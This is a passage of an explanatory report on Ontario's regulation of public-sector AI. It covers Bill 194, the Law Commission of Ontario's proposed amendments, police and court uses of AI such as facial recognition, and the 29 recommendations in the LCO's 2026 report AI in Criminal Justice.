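The LCO was more cautious about Ontario. In 2022, *Accountable AI* called for "meaningful remedies" but declined to recommend a separate right to contest AI decisions, because too many legal and technical questions were unresolved. Parents in Ontario would still depend largely on ordinary appeals, human rights complaints and judicial review, though the register and the assessment would give them better evidence.

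Most of the 300 parents would probably never appeal. Independent oversight is meant to help them, because an office that sees all the results can spot a pattern that no single applicant can. Thomas and colleagues supported such oversight but were unsure where to put it, because Ontario already has privacy and human rights commissions. They did not settle whether the office could order a ministry to switch off a system, which would matter a great deal in this case.

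### Could the rules do more harm than good?

Many people in industry, and some in government, think binding rules could slow useful services, go out of date or arrive before anyone understands the harms. In the consultations that Lindsay and Thomas describe, critics said detailed requirements might deter innovation and favour large organisations, which already have compliance departments. Developers objected to duties that begin while they are still trying out ideas. Some feared that if organisations had to publish the risks they found, they would avoid looking for them.

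Delaying a good tool also harms people. If it would cut the wait for benefits from eight weeks to two, a six-month review leaves many people short of money. Thomas and colleagues replied that regulation supports innovation by making people trust government AI. That is plausible, but they didn't estimate how much the duties they proposed would cost or how long they would delay a launch. Regulating tools according to their risk helps, since a simple tool would face fewer checks.

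The smart mix is a good answer to the worry about outdated rules, at least for technical details, but it works less well for definitions, which have to be in the statute. A New York City task force could not agree on what counts as an automated decision system, and some members feared that a broad definition would cover spreadsheets. Thomas and colleagues thought that defining the term was a real difficulty but a manageable one, as it is in other fast-moving areas of law.

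Their evidence from abroad also answers much of the worry about unknown harms, but it mostly concerns tools that score, match or identify people. A chatbot, by contrast, might wrongly tell a parent that they do not qualify for a benefit. The parent may then never apply, so there would be no decision to appeal. The 2021 report quotes law professor Teresa Scassa's warning that government actions can affect people without formally counting as decisions. A law that applies only to decisions could therefore fail to cover the chatbot's advice.

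Another difficulty with Thomas's position is that legislation may not pass. The federal directive, despite its weaknesses, has applied since 2020, while AIDA spent more than two years in Parliament without becoming law. Directives and guides are useful in the meantime, and the LCO treats its own guide as an interim measure.

A government can also meet the demand for a statute by passing a short one that leaves everything important to later regulations. The smart mix protects people only if the statute itself includes, at a minimum, a duty to disclose and assess systems and a remedy when they go wrong. Without these, the benefits applicant is still relying on the ministry's promises.

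## Mid-2024 to 2026: Ontario's AI statute and the report on criminal justice

Ontario introduced a short statute of this kind in Bill 194, two months after Thomas's article. Most of the bill was meant to protect hospitals, schools and children's aid societies from cyber attacks. The AI part had three sections and filled a page and a half. The bill became law in November 2024 and created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024.

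### What the act requires

Under the AI part of the act, a public body that uses AI must give the public information about it, set up an accountability framework and take steps to manage the risks. The act leaves almost everything else to regulations, including which bodies have these duties, what they must disclose and which uses the province forbids. An official could not tell from the act alone whether a ministry must publish its error rates, or even whether the duties apply to that ministry.

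There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to regulations, because AI changes quickly and a cabinet can rewrite a regulation much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this approach also lets the cabinet delay. In January 2025 the province brought the act's cyber security provisions into force but held back the AI provisions, which do not bind anyone until the cabinet proclaims them. A provincial directive on responsible AI use has applied to ministries and provincial agencies since December 2024, but it is an internal rule, like the federal directive.

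The act defines a public sector entity as any institution covered by Ontario's two freedom of information statutes, plus children's aid societies and school boards. The LCO read this definition as excluding AI in criminal justice and the courts. The LCO's *Paper 5 Systemic Oversight* (2025) is more careful, and states in a heading that it is unclear how far regulations will or can include police, courts and tribunals.

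The cabinet could probably extend the AI duties to police by regulation, because police boards already come under the municipal freedom of information statute. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner has heard appeals about facial recognition involving forces such as Peel's and York's, according to Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial*. Courts mostly fall outside the freedom of information statutes, so including them would be harder without an amendment.

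### Thomas's criticism and the LCO's amendments

In July 2024 Thomas said that the bill fell short of the principles in the province's own Trustworthy AI Framework. According to Burns (2024), in *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*, Thomas wanted disclosure and protection for human rights, and thought the bill's attention to privacy was important but not enough. Privacy rules would not catch, for example, a hospital that keeps every patient's data secure but uses software that puts Indigenous patients lower on a waiting list.

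In the same interview, Fritsch, the LCO's lead on criminal justice, made the sharper complaint about regulations, that the cabinet can approve them "without direct legislative oversight". Thomas was more hopeful and spoke of "extraordinary goodwill" among the groups that wanted to get AI regulation right.

The LCO made its first submission on the bill in June. Its second, made to a legislative committee on November 15, included draft amendments and named Thomas and Susie Lindsay as project leads. The LCO's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) makes ten recommendations, the first of which is to put human rights and procedural fairness beside privacy in the bill's preamble. The LCO also pointed out that Ontario had guaranteed "the right processes" for challenging decisions made with AI, but that the bill contained no such process.

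The Charter and the Human Rights Code bind public bodies whether or not an AI statute mentions them, but the LCO thought this was not enough because its earlier reports had found gaps in those laws. Its amendments would also require an agency to assess a system for discrimination and unfairness before launch, whereas under the Code a person usually complains after the system has harmed them.

Several other amendments dealt with disclosure and oversight:

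- Every public body would list its AI systems on a provincial register and notify people when a system makes or aids a decision about them.
- An AI Commissioner, chosen by unanimous agreement of an all-party panel unless the legislature unanimously decided otherwise, would oversee public sector AI and review the act within two years.
- A senior official would be responsible for each system's compliance.
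- High-risk systems already in use would get no exemption.

The notice would have to mention the person's right to contest the decision, but the draft wording did not create a new right to contest it.

The LCO's draft also left much to regulations. Audits, staff training and requirements to explain a system's results would depend on the system's risk category, and the cabinet would define the categories. A reluctant cabinet could have delayed those protections under the LCO's draft too, but it would have had less power over the commissioner, whom the legislature would appoint.

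Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, whom Thomas advises, similarly criticized the bill for leaving core protections to regulations and providing no independent oversight of AI.

The bill became law ten days after the LCO's second submission, without the LCO's proposed amendment on police and courts. The following April, Fritsch called the omission "a huge hole in the legislation" (Burns, 2025, *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI*).

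### What police and courts already use

Canadian police began using AI without waiting for a statute. *AI & Policing*, a review of how forces in Canada use and govern the technology, lists tools they use or are exploring, including facial recognition, licence plate readers, gunshot detection, social media monitoring and software that helps write police reports. Fritsch told Burns that plate readers become especially powerful when police link them to other data, such as the trail a person's phone leaves on Wi-Fi networks across a city.

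Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with those of stored pictures. If two sets are similar enough, it reports a possible match. An investigator may use it to search police photographs for a suspect recorded by a shop's camera. Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list.

The second use can produce many mistakes even when the software is rarely wrong. In 2024, live systems in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces, according to *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) in the Canadian Bar Association's CBA National Magazine. Suppose almost none of those people were on a watch list and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000. This hypothetical error rate is low, but it would still produce about 460 wrong alerts, each of which could lead to a police stop. The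 police could reduce wrong alerts by requiring a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

CBA National Magazine reported that Canadian prosecutors may also use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, for research and legal memos. Courts have used AI to produce transcripts and help write judgments. A precedent invented by AI in a prosecutor's memo could affect whether someone goes to jail, even though these uses look more routine than scanning a crowd.

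### From issue papers to a final report

The LCO began consulting on these uses in April 2025 with five issue papers. Thomas and Fritsch wrote the introduction, and the others cover police, bail and sentencing, trials and appeals, and oversight. The contributors included a defence lawyer and staff from Legal Aid Ontario, the privacy commissioner's office, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Ministry of the Attorney General. The LCO's *Executive Summary and Consultation Questions* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the papers do not necessarily represent the LCO's views. The papers' criticisms of Bill 194 are therefore those of their writers, even where the LCO had made the same points in its own name.

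The LCO took written submissions until July 2025 and held events, including a Toronto roundtable on AI evidence and a Vancouver roundtable on police facial recognition. It heard from more than 1,400 people across Ontario, according to CBA National Magazine.

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) reports "broad consensus on the need for clear legal standards" in its *Project Overview*. Such a consensus is easier to reach than agreement on what the standards should be. A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer may both want a clear law on live facial recognition, the chief to permit it and the lawyer to ban it. The LCO's *Toronto Roundtable Report* (2025) warns readers not to treat any opinion it records as a consensus view.

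The LCO had hoped to finish by early 2026 but published the final report, *AI in Criminal Justice*, on October 22. Fritsch and Thomas wrote it, so its reasoning is partly Thomas's own, while the recommendations are the LCO's. In the executive summary, they wrote that many AI tools can improve investigations and make criminal proceedings fairer and more efficient. They also wrote that predictive policing, facial recognition and generative AI had "proven risks" to rights, which fall most heavily on racialized and low-income communities. In a statement that So quotes, they said no Canadian government had yet enacted laws or regulations on AI use by police or criminal courts.

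### The 29 recommendations

The LCO divides its recommendations into six groups:

| Recommendations | Subject | What the LCO wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Provincial framework | Common guidance for everyone in the criminal justice system |
| 4–9 | Legislation | A binding minimum for all criminal justice AI |
| 10–15 | Risk management | Categories of risk, with measures to reduce it |
| 16–20 | Oversight and buying | A public register, standard assessments and a supervisory body |
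| 21–24 | Evidence | Rules for evidence that AI creates or enhances |
| 25–29 | Access to justice | Help for accused people, their lawyers and institutions |

The framework would cover police, prosecutors, courts, defence lawyers and legal aid together. A single case can pass through all of them. Police may find a suspect with facial recognition, a prosecutor may summarise the file with AI, and a judge may then see a risk score. If each institution checks only its own tool, a mistake at the first step can carry through to the last without anyone noticing.

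The framework would also guarantee judicial independence. Ontario's Attorney General is responsible for both prosecutions and running the courts. If the ministry chose the software that judges use to research or draft decisions, the prosecution would have some influence over the judge's tools in every criminal case.

Under the LCO's proposal, Ontario could either amend the 2024 act or pass companion laws. AI systems would have to comply with the Charter, human rights and privacy law, and the rules of fair criminal procedure. Much of this law already applies to police. The legislation would add duties that police and courts would have to meet whether or not anyone sues, such as mandatory disclosure, impact assessments designed for criminal justice, and continuing audits.

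The statute's preamble would make AI systems subject to a precautionary principle. In environmental law, this principle means that a government may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of the harm. Applied to police AI, it would favour holding a tool back until there is good evidence that it is safe, instead of using it until someone proves harm. This fits Thomas's argument for acting early.

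Precaution also has a drawback, since an unused tool cannot help find a missing child or clear an innocent suspect. The LCO's choice to put the principle in a preamble also limits its effect. Canadian courts use a preamble to interpret the rest of a statute, but it does not normally create duties by itself. Another section would have to set out who must prove that a tool is safe, and to whom.

Risk categories would settle part of this. In the 2024 interview, Fritsch described a "sliding scale", with an AI spell checker at one end and a system that decides who gets bail at the other. The LCO wants the legislation to make the categories mandatory, so that a police force couldn't write more lenient ones for itself. The law would need to classify uses as well as products, because the same facial recognition software poses a smaller risk when an officer uses it to search for one robbery suspect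 than when it scans everyone at a protest.

The LCO proposes a dedicated body to supervise AI in criminal justice. Until that body exists, the LCO would give extra duties to the Inspector General of Policing, which checks that forces follow provincial policing law, and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which handles public complaints about police. Forces would report their AI use to both agencies, and an annual public report would follow. This is a quick solution for police, but neither agency supervises prosecutors or judges.

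The same group of recommendations covers what governments buy and where their data go. The LCO uses the term "digital sovereignty", which generally means keeping control of data and systems under a country's own law. An Ontario police force that stored records of drivers' movements with a foreign company, for example, would need to know who else could obtain them. According to CBA National Magazine, several advocacy groups claim that the Los Angeles police shared data from Flock Safety, a private supplier of licence plate readers, with U.S. federal immigration authorities.

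Ontario could not write the evidence rules alone, because it shares responsibility for criminal justice with Parliament. The LCO therefore proposes a joint federal and provincial committee to recommend basic safeguards.

Enhanced video would be one problem. Software that sharpens a blurred face may add details that the camera never recorded, so a jury could see a clear picture of someone who was not there. Deepfakes, which are realistic recordings made with AI, also cast doubt on real recordings. UBC's *How AI can support—not undermine—criminal justice* describes how parties have begun to allege that the other side's evidence is fake. A court then needs a way to test the allegation, even when the recording is real.

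Defence lawyers would need money and expertise to use any such rules. The LCO wants the Attorney General's ministry to give Legal Aid Ontario more funding for cases with AI evidence. It also wants Legal Aid Ontario to set up an AI Centre of Excellence, which would train lawyers, set standards of competence, do research and support test cases.

Thomas and Fritsch both used to work at Legal Aid Ontario, so a sceptic might discount the request a little. But a right to challenge a facial match is of little use to an accused person who cannot pay an expert to examine it, and a shared centre would be cheaper than having every lawyer hire someone to study the same product.

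### Why not leave it to the courts?

Judges have already begun to deal with AI. *Canadian Lawyer* counted 388 Canadian decisions that refer to it. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* records rulings that apply existing privacy law to facial recognition, although Canada has no express statutory rules on AI in criminal proceedings. Courts could go on developing the law case by case, as they have for other new technologies.

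Fritsch told Burns in 2024 that this would "cause a lot of problems", because a criminal case can narrow to a set of technical facts. A judge might exclude a facial match because the camera image was too blurry. That ruling would help the accused, but it would not settle whether police may scan crowds, how often they must test the software or what they must tell the public.

Many uses of police AI never reach a judge. If an officer stops a woman because of a wrong alert and lets her go after ten minutes, there is no trial at which to examine the software. Someone who pleads guilty may never learn that police found them through a facial recognition search. Even a judge who sees the whole problem cannot set up a public register or increase the legal aid budget.

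Courts still matter because Charter rulings bind police now, while the LCO's statute may take years or never pass. Judges would also have to interpret the statute and decide what happens when police break it. The LCO's proposals would give judges clearer rules to apply and defence lawyers more information to present in court.

### Self-governance and the response so far

Police services could also write their own rules. The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's force, has a policy on AI, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, has a transparency program. UBC links both measures to the controversy over Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs.

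The best argument for self-governance is that these police forces acted while legislatures did not. A local board can also revise a policy soon after a problem appears, and it may understand its force's needs better than a ministry. Local control can restrain police too. CBA National Magazine reported that more than 50 American cities cancelled their Flock licences in 2026 without waiting for a national law.

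The weakness of local rules is that a police force can choose not to adopt any. Vancouver's police promised a policy after the Clearview affair but had not produced one when the UBC article appeared, while they were seeking access to the city's traffic cameras. Local rules also mean that protection from facial recognition can differ from one city to the next. Fritsch told CBA National Magazine that self-governance models exist, "but we need more comprehensive, coherent policies". A provincial minimum would not prevent Toronto from adopting stricter rules.

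By early December 2026, about six weeks after publication, news coverage had included no official response to the report from the Ontario government and no reactions from police services, defence lawyers' associations or civil liberties groups. The project's advisory committee included the Toronto police's chief information security officer, two directors from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and officials from two Ontario ministries, but committee members did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. The ministry responsible for Bill 194 had told Burns in July 2024 that it would "thoroughly review all feedback" on that bill.
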